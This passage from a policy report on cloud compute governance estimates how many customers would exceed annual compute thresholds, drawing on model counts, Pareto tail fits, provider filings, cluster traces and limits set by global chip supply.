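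Still, two much smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu compared the research computing bills of Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final training runs made up 12.3 percent of the bill at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Much of the difference comes from Hailuo, MiniMax's family of video models. Without Hailuo's training cost, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

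These are all shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a job fails. The share of spending is more useful for a provider that sees only chip-hours.

Suppose a provider reviews any customer that uses 7 million H100-hours in a year, which is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. If final training runs take between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of a developer's chip-hours, the developer would reach that threshold with only 0.7 to 1.6 million hours of final runs, or between 1 × 10^24 and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation. The amount is lower still if the developer also uses the chips to serve users. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer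 with that split would reach the threshold with half as much final training.

A total-use rule at 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover many of the developers that a single-run rule would miss unless its threshold were near 10^24. Kumar and Manning's totals for the end of 2023 included almost five times as many notable models above 10^24 as above 10^25. These totals count models rather than customers, but the gap suggests a total-use rule could cover several times as many developers as a single-run rule at the same threshold.

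A firm's largest training run can shrink while the total compute it rents grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet its total research spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI would have looked like a smaller customer if measured by its largest run, even though its providers were renting it far more compute.

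A rule based on total use would barely distinguish between customers at the lowest candidate threshold, 10^23 FLOP in a year. Eight H100s running continuously at 40 percent utilisation would reach that total. A standard H100 server contains eight, so any customer that kept one server busy all year would qualify. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year would take about 800 H100s, and reaching 10^26 would take about 8,000.

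### Customers without a listed model

MiniMax shows how a firm can pass the threshold on total compute use alone. It has no model among the 33. It rents all its research computing from cloud companies, and spent $141 million on it between October 2024 and September 2025. Even at $3 per chip-hour, that would have bought 47 million chip-hours, nearly seven times the threshold.

A rule that applies only to single training runs might miss MiniMax. The largest item in Denain and Wu's estimate of MiniMax's training costs is the video model Hailuo 02, at $5 million to $51 million with a median of $18 million. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million at 40 percent utilisation and $22 million at 25 percent. The median falls between these two figures, so it is unclear whether MiniMax ever made a run above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

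Reflection AI, a start-up also absent from the list, has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. The price in Google's deal with SpaceX is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, based on Epoch AI's conversion of the chips involved. At a similar price, Reflection would get about 33 million H100-equivalent hours a month and pass the threshold in its first week.

Adding these two firms to the earlier figures gives the following totals.

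| Step at 10^25 FLOP | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers on the list | 12 | 12 |
| Less those assumed to rent nothing on this scale | 4 | 2 |
| Possible renters | 8 | 10 |
| Renters with published evidence | 4 | 6 |
| Known additions | 1 (MiniMax) | 2 (MiniMax, Reflection) |
| Total firms | 5 to 9 | 8 to 12 |
| Firm-provider pairs with published evidence, at least | 8 | 18 |

The true number of customers could be much higher than the upper figures, which add only two customers whose deals happen to have been disclosed or reported. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Some of the rest run recommendation systems at Google and Meta, which own their chips. Epoch AI suggests that smaller language-model developers, companies that serve other firms'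 downloadable models, and work on video, biology and robotics use part of the remainder, but it does not estimate how many firms this includes.

A company that only serves models does not appear on a model list, because it trains none, but it would qualify under a total-use rule with about 800 H100s. Whether it should qualify depends on what the rule measures. Serving uses chips less intensively than training. If utilisation were 10 percent, 7 million chip-hours would be only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a provider that counted chip-hours would flag a customer that had performed a quarter of the threshold's operations.

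Scientific computing creates a larger mismatch. Epoch AI notes that research bodies such as the US national laboratories use large clusters for traditional supercomputing as well as AI. Those that own their clusters are not cloud customers, but a university that rented 1,000 H100s for climate simulation would be. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, and the H100's peak 64-bit speed is roughly a fifteenth of its peak 16-bit speed. The university could therefore use more than enough chip-hours to trigger a review while staying far below 10^25 operations. A studio that rented the same chips to render a film would also trigger a review without training any AI.

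Other firms look like large AI users but would not be counted. Rahman and colleagues found that the writing services YouChat and Rytr had no models of their own and sent their users' requests to OpenAI's models. The chips that process those requests are used under the account of whoever runs OpenAI's models.

It can also be unclear which firm counts as the customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through their own platforms, and Anthropic pays for the computing. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. The arrangement might make Microsoft a fifth provider for Anthropic, adding another pair of provider and customer. OpenAI, by contrast, did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Those chips may have been equivalent to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's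 own fleet. Providers that count customers by their bills would attribute the compute used to serve Claude to Anthropic, but would not attribute the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to any developer, although the chips do much the same work in both cases.

### Resellers, leases and subsidiaries

Suppose a reseller rents 5,000 H100s and divides them equally among 50 clients. Over a year, the reseller's account uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, while each client uses only about 1.2 × 10^24. The provider would review one account, but it would have nobody to review if the rule applied the threshold to each client instead of the reseller.

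The opposite error is more serious for due diligence. A developer could rent 500 H100s from each of three resellers and use nearly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, with no reseller supplying more than 6.3 × 10^24. Even if all three resellers had large accounts with the same provider, the provider could review each reseller without learning that the developer existed.

The January 2024 cloud proposal tried to address part of this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a foreign reseller as any foreign person who opens an account with a US provider to supply some or all of its services to a third party. The reseller would have had to verify its foreign clients' identities and tell the provider about any that trained a covered large model. The provider would have passed these reports to the Commerce Department. The reports would have revealed single large training runs, but not the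 total compute that one client used across several resellers.

A company that leases a whole data centre may not count as a cloud customer. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, the data centre would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 25 hours, enough to exceed any threshold in this range. The Bureau described cloud infrastructure as servers that customers use without directly taking on the cost of maintaining and operating them. If SpaceX runs the machines, Anthropic is a cloud customer under that description. A tenant that took over a building and ran the machines itself might not be, and the count would then be most likely to leave out the largest rentals.

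A company that appears to own its compute may actually rent it through a financing arrangement. Outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres, and Epoch AI expects the same to be true of Hyperion, a site that Meta is building. Such arrangements often involve a separate company set up for the purpose. If that company owned the chips and leased them to Meta, Meta would formally be a customer. Epoch AI would still list Meta as the owner, because it assigns ownership informally.

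Cloud companies also rent from one another. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller AI-focused providers and rents it out to its own customers. If it rented 10,000 H100s from CoreWeave and passed them all to one developer, both companies would record the same 88 million chip-hours a year. CoreWeave would report Microsoft as a large customer, and Microsoft would report the developer. Adding up their reports would count two customers, although only the developer used the chips.

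Excluding every buyer that is itself a cloud company would not solve the problem. Google could use the chips it rents from SpaceX for its own models, which would make it the end user, or it could rent them out again. SpaceX would need to know which to determine whether Google belonged in the count.

One developer can count as several customers if it rents through subsidiaries. If a foreign developer's companies in Singapore and Ireland each rent 500 H100s from the same provider, each account comes to about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP a year. The two accounts pass 10^25 only when combined, and the provider would have to trace both to the same parent to see this. The November 2026 export rule requires this tracing, but only for restricted countries.

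The count also depends on the provider's own structure. The cloud proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, as commenters on an earlier version had urged. A foreign developer could have avoided the rule by signing with a US provider's subsidiary in Ireland instead of its American parent. The published number of large customers would have fallen by one, even though the developer used the same amount of computing.

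## How unevenly cloud use is spread among customers

Published evidence from late 2026 identifies 8 to 12 firms that rent more than 10^25 FLOP a year. To estimate how many customers a lower threshold would cover, a regulator also needs to know how quickly that number grows as the threshold falls, which depends on how unevenly computing use is spread among customers.

Cloud use almost certainly has a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large customers account for most of the total. A provider's largest customer can use thousands of times as much as a typical one.

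### The Pareto formula

The usual description of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who studied incomes. If N(above T) is the number of customers above a threshold T, and T0 is a lower threshold at which the number is known, then

N(above T) = N(above T0) × (T0/T)^a.

The tail exponent, a, determines how fast the number of customers above a threshold falls as the threshold rises. Each tenfold rise divides that number by 10^a, which is about 3.2 if a is 0.5 and 10 if a is 1. The table starts with 1,000 customers above 10^23 FLOP.

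| Exponent | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

The formula can also use the number of firms above a high threshold to estimate the number above a lower one. If 8 to 12 firms are above 10^25, an exponent of 0.5 implies 80 to 120 above 10^23, while an exponent of 1 implies 800 to 1,200. A modest error in the exponent therefore changes the estimate more than missing a few firms at the top.

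An exponent of 1 or less requires an upper limit on how much a customer can use, because total use would otherwise be infinite. With an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold band of use has about a third as many customers as the band below it, but each customer uses about ten times as much. Customers between 10^25 and 10^26 would therefore use 3.2 times as much in total as those between 10^24 and 10^25, and so on for each higher band. With an exponent of 1, every band uses the same amount, so the total has no limit. Use per band shrinks fast enough to give a finite total only if the exponent is above 1.

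Even with only 1,000 customers and an exponent of 0.5, the formula predicts one customer above 10^29 FLOP. Using that much in a year would take about 8 million H100s at 40 percent utilisation, roughly half the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The curve must therefore bend downward before it reaches 10^29 FLOP.

A simple correction is to assume that no customer can exceed some maximum, M. The formula becomes

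N(above T) = N(above T0) × [(T0/T)^a − (T0/M)^a] / [1 − (T0/M)^a].

With a maximum of 10^27 FLOP and an exponent of 0.5, 91 of the 1,000 customers are above 10^25 FLOP and 22 are above 10^26, compared with 100 and 32 without a maximum. The proportional reduction grows as the threshold approaches the maximum, so extrapolating from an exponent estimated at low thresholds will overstate the number of customers near the maximum.

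### The slope of the model counts

Counts at two thresholds are enough to calculate an exponent. Divide the logarithm of the ratio between the counts by the logarithm of the ratio between the thresholds. In spring 2025, at least 324 known models were above 10^23 FLOP and about 30 were above 10^25, which gives

a = log10(324/30) / log10(10^25/10^23) = 1.03 / 2 ≈ 0.5.

The distribution is much steeper between 10^25 and 10^26. Only two models were above 10^26, which gives an exponent of about 1.2 for this range. If the lower exponent had continued, nine or ten models would have been above 10^26.

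The steeper figure is fragile because it rests on so few models. A third model would have lowered it to 1.0, and one fewer would have raised it to 1.5. Still, a steep drop is expected at that scale because developers had only just begun to train such large models. Epoch AI dates the first, Grok-3, to February 2025. The exponent also rose with compute among the notable models at the end of 2023, but at a lower level. It was 0.45 between 10^23 and 10^24 and 0.68 between 10^24 and 10^25, and no model exceeded 10^26. As the largest runs grow, the steep part of the distribution should shift to higher compute, so an exponent measured close to one year's largest run will be too steep for the same threshold a few years later.

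The shape of the curve also varies from year to year, for less obvious reasons. Epoch AI found no clear trend between 2010 and 2024, but the differences between years were large enough to change its predicted model counts by up to a factor of two.

The more serious weakness is at the low end, where the lists are least complete. If the true number of models above 10^23 were twice the known 324, the exponent would be 0.67, and if it were four times the known number, the exponent would be 0.82. Using only the 84 notable models with a compute estimate would give 0.22. Models missing at the top would lower the exponent instead, to about 0.4 if the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out were added to the 33 on its later list above 10^25.

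An earlier count is too vague to narrow the range. In March 2024, Rahman and colleagues reported 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and "hundreds" above 10^22. The exponent between those levels would be 0.4 if "hundreds" means 200 and 1.0 if it means 800.

The model lists therefore suggest an exponent of about 0.5 between 10^23 and 10^25. The true exponent for models is probably higher, because the lists are incomplete at the low end.

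### Why customers may follow a different curve

A customer's total compute use is larger than that of its biggest training run, but that alone would not change the exponent. Suppose every customer used ten times as much compute in a year as in its largest run. The number of customers above 10^25 in total use would then equal the number with a run above 10^24. If the exponent for largest runs were 0.5, 3.2 times as many customers would exceed any given threshold in total use as in a single run, and the exponent for total use would also be 0.5.

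The slope changes if the multiple differs between large and small customers. The largest developers serve finished models to millions of users, which adds to their total compute use without adding a training run. If this gives them a higher multiple than small developers, the exponent for total use will be lower than the exponent for runs. The evidence on spending is too thin to establish this pattern. Final runs took a smaller share of research computing at OpenAI than at Z.ai or MiniMax, but these are only three firms.

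Grouping models by developer probably raises the exponent. The 33 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. No published average covers the 324 models above 10^23, but some developers at that level also had many models. Rahman and colleagues credited Meta with a dozen downloadable models by spring 2024. If the average at 10^23 were 1.5, there would be 216 developers, and the exponent between the two levels would be 0.63. Excluding four developers that own their chips leaves eight above 10^25 and raises the exponent to 0.72. This assumes that every developer at the lower level rents, which is too simple, but owning enough chips is much more common among the largest developers.

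Customers that never publish a model are also missing from these calculations. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator said that Caterpillar would use the company's cloud to train specialised models for autonomous construction equipment. He also named two new customers, Flow Traders and IMC, that develop models there for quantitative trading, and trading firms have good reason to keep their models private. Intrator did not say how much compute any of these customers used, so we cannot tell which thresholds they pass. If most customers that don't publish models are small, including them would raise the exponent.

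On the same call, Intrator said that CoreWeave had passed 1 billion tracked training runs on its platform. Most must have been small experiments that no public list would include. The figure also suggests that some providers hold records of individual runs as well as billing records, at least for customers that use their tracking software.

### What company filings show

US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that brings in at least 10 percent of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. For specialised AI cloud companies, these disclosures are the most regular public evidence of how unevenly customers spend.

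CoreWeave, whose figures go back furthest, got 77 percent of its revenue from two customers, according to the prospectus it filed before its stock market listing (Fortune, 2025). The prospectus named Microsoft, itself a cloud provider, as the larger of the two. In CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March, the largest customer accounted for 45 percent of revenue and the second for 20 percent. A year earlier, the largest had accounted for 72 percent, and no other customer reached 10 percent. The largest customer's share was down to 30 percent by the quarter to September 2026, according to Sean's *Customer Concentration, Explained* (2026). At Nebius, a similar company, the largest customer's share was 33 percent in the same quarter.

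CoreWeave also discloses its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts. The largest customer's share of this backlog fell from about 85 percent at the start of 2025 to about 50 percent in the second quarter and 35 percent in the third, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

The backlogs of much larger companies depend just as heavily on one AI developer. Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted commercial revenue at the end of 2025, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. The day after Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion as of the end of August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, about two-thirds of that total.

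| Company | Period | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 2024 | Revenue | Two customers: 77% |
| CoreWeave | January–March 2025 | Revenue | Largest: 72% |
| CoreWeave | January–March 2026 | Revenue | Largest: 45%; second: 20% |
| CoreWeave | July–September 2026 | Revenue | Largest: 30% |
| Nebius | July–September 2026 | Revenue | Largest: 33% |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Backlog | Largest: about 35% |
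| Microsoft | December 2025 | Commercial backlog | OpenAI: about 45% |
| Oracle | August 2025 | Backlog | OpenAI: about two-thirds, from a press report |

The largest customer's spending at CoreWeave can grow even as its share of revenue falls. Forty-five percent of the company's $2.08 billion revenue in early 2026 is $935 million. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the September quarter, and 30 percent of that is $1.1 billion. Even at $4 per H100-hour, $1.1 billion in a quarter would buy 10^25 FLOP every two or three days. The largest customer may not be the same firm in each quarter, however, because CoreWeave labels its customers with letters and warns that a letter can refer to different customers in different periods.

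These figures barely narrow down the number of customers above a threshold. In early 2026, customers other than the top two brought in 35 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, about $730 million in the quarter or $2.9 billion a year. If each of them spent exactly $14 million a year, the cost of 10^25 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, about 207 would reach the threshold, but if each spent slightly less, none would. Counting the top two, the filing is therefore consistent with any number from 2 to about 210 customers at 10^25 FLOP a year. At $4 per chip-hour the upper figure falls to about 105, but the range is still too wide to plan with.

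The sizes of the top two customers do not determine the exponent either. The largest paid 2.25 times as much as the second largest. For customers drawn at random from a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the probability that this ratio exceeds r is r^(−a). A ratio above 2.25 would occur 67 percent of the time with an exponent of 0.5 and 44 percent of the time with an exponent of 1, so the observed ratio hardly favours one exponent over the other.

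Revenue is also an imperfect measure of compute, especially when prices change. CoreWeave's finance chief said on its second-quarter call that the company raised prices by about 25 percent in July 2026. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reported that rents for chips of the H100's generation and the one before rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. A customer paying $75 million a year that renewed its contract at 40 percent more would pass $100 million a year without renting any more chips.

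Different customers can pay different prices at the same time. Suppose the largest customer signed early at $2 per chip-hour, and everyone else pays $2.50. If the largest customer brings in 30 percent of revenue, it uses 35 percent of the chip-hours. Revenue also includes storage, networking and software, which further weakens the link between a customer's share of revenue and its share of chip-hours.

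Backlog is an even less accurate measure of compute use because it covers years of future service, some of it in data centres that do not yet exist. CoreWeave expected to recognise only 36 percent of its $98.8 billion in unfulfilled obligations as revenue within two years of March 2026. At a provider with many pay-as-you-go customers, backlog would also exaggerate the largest customers' share, because it omits customers without long contracts.

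Committed contracts accounted for 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, leaving about $42 million a quarter from on-demand use. At $2 per chip-hour, at most 11 customers could have reached 10^25 FLOP in a year through on-demand rental alone. Almost every CoreWeave customer above that level must therefore have signed a contract, so the company could probably find these customers in its sales records before they used the chips.

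CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* states that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, so the largest cloud users account for a greater share of its business than is typical of the whole market.

DigitalOcean rents servers mainly to small firms and independent developers. In the third quarter of 2025, customers paying at a rate of more than $100,000 a year brought in about 26 percent of its $230 million revenue. Their spending comes to roughly $240 million a year, so there were at most about 2,400 of them. At $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 would buy 7 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the lowest candidate threshold. But much of DigitalOcean's business is ordinary web hosting, which needs no AI chips, so far fewer than 2,400 of its customers are likely to be near that threshold.

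A count of customers above a fixed level of spending would be more useful than any of these shares. CoreWeave said on its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the number of customers bringing in more than $100 million over 12 months had tripled. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The growth rate alone doesn't give a point on the curve, because the count could have risen from 2 to 6 or from 10 to 30. The count itself would give one point, and a second count at $10 million would be enough for a first estimate of the exponent.

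### What market inquiries show

Competition authorities can obtain data that companies do not publish. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, completed a study of the whole cloud market in October 2023 and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority, which published its final decision in July 2025.

UK regulators' best-known findings on the cloud market concern concentration among sellers. Ofcom estimated that Amazon and Microsoft together earned 70 to 80 percent of UK cloud infrastructure revenue in 2022. The Competition and Markets Authority estimated that each received 30 to 40 percent of UK customers' cloud spending in 2024.

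A cloud provider's market share does not measure how its revenue is divided among customers. Two providers could have equal shares even if one served a few very large customers and the other served thousands of small ones. Market shares do suggest which providers' records to check. Two companies would hold the records of most large British users if AI customers chose providers in the same proportions as other cloud customers. That assumption is doubtful because the leading developers rent so much from specialised companies such as CoreWeave.

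Even a table of spending by customer size from such an inquiry would need careful interpretation. Banks, retailers and government departments spend large sums on databases and storage without training a model, and they would fill the upper bands of a table that covered all cloud services. So an exponent for cloud spending could be quite different from one for AI chips. A regulator that wanted the exponent for AI chips would have to ask providers for chip-hours separately.

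### What records from shared clusters show

Some companies have released detailed usage records (traces) from clusters that their own staff share. These measure computing directly, which no company filing does.

The most extreme result comes from Google. *Borg: the Next Generation* (Tirmazi et al., 2020) analysed records from May 2019 for eight clusters run by Borg, the system that assigns Google's work to machines. The largest 1 percent of jobs used more than 99 percent of the computing. The upper tail fitted a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.69, close to the 0.72 calculated above for developers that rent.

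The agreement is probably a coincidence. A job at Google can range from a calculation that lasts seconds to a service that runs for weeks, and Borg mostly manages ordinary processors. A ranking of jobs can also differ from a ranking of customers. Someone who submits 10,000 small jobs may use more computing than someone who submits one large job, but only the large job would rank near the top.

Two sets of usage records from China cover AI chips and identify users. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) covers two months of work from about 1,300 users on more than 6,000 chips at Alibaba. The most active 5 percent of users ran 77 percent of the task instances, the separate pieces into which the system divides a task. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2021) covers six months of records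 from Helios, a group of clusters at the AI company SenseTime, where the top 5 percent of users took 45 to 60 percent of the chip time.

The SenseTime figure is more useful than the Alibaba one because it counts chip time. The Alibaba figure counts task instances, which can be short or long, so it could be far from the top users' share of computing.

Neither figure is enough to determine an exponent, because different distributions can have the same share at the top. The table applies the corrected Pareto formula to two hypothetical groups of 1,000 customers, all between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP.

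| | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers above 10^25 | 91 | 10 |
| Customers above 10^26 | 22 | 1 |
| Share of compute used by the top 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of compute used by the top 5% | 84% | 68% |

In both groups, the top 1 percent of customers use half of the compute, but nine times as many customers exceed a threshold of 10^25 in the first group as in the second. The groups differ in total compute use, which the top 1 percent's share doesn't show.

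Compute use was spread more evenly among SenseTime's users than in either hypothetical group. This could be because the company divided a fixed number of chips among its staff. An employee who wants more chips has to compete with colleagues for them, while a cloud customer with enough money can ask a provider to build a new data centre. SenseTime's users also all belonged to one firm, so if SenseTime had rented the cluster, its provider would have recorded a single customer.

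For these reasons, the traces are better evidence that computing use has a heavy tail than of the tail's exponent among cloud customers. They also date from 2019 and 2020, before the largest training runs reached 10^25 FLOP.

### What a provider would have to publish

A provider could determine the exponent for its own customers with a short table that names none of them. The table would show how many customers exceeded each of several levels of use over the same 12 months. The levels should span the candidate thresholds and be measured in H100-equivalent hours, so that price changes do not affect them. The customer numbers in this example are invented.

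| H100-equivalent hours in a year | FLOP at 40 percent utilisation | Customers above the level |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 10^23 | 400 |
| 700,000 | 10^24 | 130 |
| 7 million | 10^25 | 40 |
| 70 million | 10^26 | 9 |

The exponents between successive rows are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.65. This provider's customers would follow a Pareto curve with an exponent of about 0.5 up to 10^25, above which their number would fall faster. Checking whether the exponent stays constant takes at least three rows, since two rows give only one exponent.

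Instead of the full table of counts, the provider could publish only n, the number of customers above the lowest level T0, and the average of ln(x/T0) for those customers, where x is each customer's use. For a Pareto distribution without a maximum, the best estimate of the exponent a is 1 divided by that average, and its standard error is about a/√n. If the exponent were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.17 with nine customers and 0.05 with 100, which is easily precise enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1. But these two numbers cannot show whether the curve bends, so the table of counts is better.

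The counts would mean little unless the provider also explained what it counted as a customer. It would need to combine accounts with the same ultimate parent company, list resellers separately and leave out its own laboratories. It should also separate training compute from serving compute where it can.

One provider's table would still describe only that provider, and adding several tables together would distort the result. Suppose a developer uses 4 million chip-hours at each of two providers. Its total of 8 million is above 10^25 FLOP, but each provider would count it only at 10^24. The combined table would have one customer too few at the higher level and one too many at the lower, so the estimated exponent would be too high. To correct this, someone would have to match customers across providers. Providers are unlikely to share customer lists with competitors, so a regulator would probably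 have to collect the lists and publish only the combined counts.

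## The limit that chip supply sets on the number of large customers

Every customer above a threshold has used at least that much computing, and the world has a limited number of AI chips. Dividing all the computing that customers could rent in a year by the threshold therefore gives the most customers that could exceed it:

highest possible number of customers = rentable FLOP per year / threshold.

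This top-down method needs no list of models or firms, so its limit also covers customers that publish nothing. But the real number of large customers could reach the limit only if every customer used exactly the threshold amount.

One million H100-equivalents running all year at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. That could supply at most 125,000 customers using 10^23 FLOP each, 1,250 using 10^25 or 125 using 10^26.

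A provider can make the same calculation for its own chips. With 50,000 H100s, it could have at most 62 customers above 10^25 FLOP a year, or six above 10^26. A provider with fewer than about 800 H100s could not have any customer above 10^25.

### From chips sold to chips for rent

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The estimate comes mainly from the makers' revenue, analysts' figures and press reports. Most of the 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's own chips. The total leaves out smaller chip makers and includes retired chips, but the retired chips make little difference because most of the stock is recent.

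Some of the chips sold by a given date are not yet running. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, and the cloud provider then has to install the servers. CoreWeave took about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the chips running at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100-equivalents if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

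The next step is to subtract the chips that owners keep for themselves. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation and says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which leaves 2 million for its own use. Meta has no cloud division and owned 2.3 million, of which about 1.8 million were running if we assume the same one-quarter delay. SpaceXAI used about 0.6 million, nearly all its own. Subtracting these three amounts from 16 million leaves 11.6 million that customers could have rented.

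The true figure is lower, because several other owners also keep chips for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Without Google and Meta, the other three have about 5.5 million operational H100-equivalents. Oracle mainly rents out its chips, but Amazon and Microsoft also run their own AI laboratories and products, and Epoch AI does not know how they divide their chips between these uses and cloud customers. If the three companies kept a quarter of their chips, the rentable total would fall by another 1.4 million.

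The half share assigned to Google's cloud is also too high, since it includes chips that serve Google's own Gemini models to business customers, who buy model outputs and rent no chips. China adds further uncertainty, because about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and a US rule would not reach the part that Chinese companies own.

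On these figures, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 7.5 million of the 11.6 million chips that could be for rent. A regulator that asked only these four for customer counts would cover roughly two-thirds of those chips.

### How far the limit could be off

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a supply of 11.6 million H100-equivalents limits the number of large customers to 14,500. If the chip total is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the limit could be from about 9,700 to 22,000. An installation delay of two quarters would lower the limit by 25%.

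The 40 percent assumption suits a well-run training job better than a whole fleet. Epoch AI notes that data centres' average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If chips stood idle for the remaining 20 to 40 percent of the time, the limit would fall to between 8,700 and 11,600.

The limit could be higher if customers train at lower precision. Most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch AI's *Methodology* can establish. This doubles the chips' speed, so the same chips could support 29,000 customers at a threshold of 10^25. If the rule counts chip-hours instead, neither utilisation nor precision affects the limit. The 11.6 million chips provide about 102 billion chip-hours a year, which at 7 million per customer again gives a limit of 14,500.

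The calculation also treats the stock of chips at the end of 2025 as if it had run for the full year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, the chips would have done only about 60 percent as much computation in 2025 as the year-end stock could do in twelve months.

### Removing the largest renters

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic had 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). These two customers rented nearly all of their combined 2.9 million, which could have supported about 3,600 customers at 10^25 FLOP each.

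| Chips included, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Most customers above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operational chips | 16 | 2 million | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Less known use by owners | 11.6 | 1.45 million | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| Less OpenAI and Anthropic | 8.7 | 1.09 million | 10,900 | 1,090 |

The last row excludes those two customers, but its count is still far too high. The remaining customers also differ in size, and each one well above the threshold leaves far fewer chips for others. A customer with 100,000 H100s uses as many chips as 125 customers at 10^25.

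The capped Pareto curve shows roughly how much chip supply limits the number of large customers. If customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic rented all of the remaining 8.7 million H100-equivalents, their combined use would be 1.09 × 10^29 FLOP a year. If each used between 10^23 FLOP a year and some maximum, the curve would determine how many customers share that total.

| Tail exponent | Largest customer, FLOP a year | Customers above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
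|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^27 | 10,900 | 990 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 10^28 | 3,400 | 340 | 98 |
| 1 | 10^27 | 118,000 | 1,170 | 107 |
| 1 | 10^28 | 95,000 | 950 | 94 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 3.5 at 10^25 and 35 at 10^23. Chip supply therefore narrows the estimated number of customers much more at the higher thresholds, where most of the computing is, than at 10^23.

All the counts in the table fall in proportion if customers rent less. If owners used half of the 8.7 million chips themselves, the range at 10^25 would be about 170 to 590 customers, still far more than the 8 to 12 firms found from published evidence. Either many large renters have gone unnoticed, owners keep more of their chips than they disclose, or the curve is wrong.

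Providers could report counts above the limit, because chips that one cloud company rents from another and then rents to its own customers appear in both companies' records.

### The limit in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2025 would have grown to about 42 million a year later.

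Adding up quarterly sales gives a similar answer. Chip makers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continues for three more quarters, the total will reach 39 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement doesn't show that the data is correct.

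If 40 million chips are in operation and owners keep the same share as before, customers could rent about 29 million. At most about 36,000 customers could then exceed 10^25 FLOP. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have probably taken much of the increase. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected each to roughly quadruple its compute during the year, which would bring their combined total to about 11.7 million chips and raise their share of rentable chips from 25 to 40 percent. The limit for all other customers would then be about 22,000.

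### Sites above the cluster threshold

The 2023 executive order set a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision to reach. The 11.6 million rentable chips at the end of 2025 could have formed at most 115 such clusters. Without the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic used, the maximum falls to 86.

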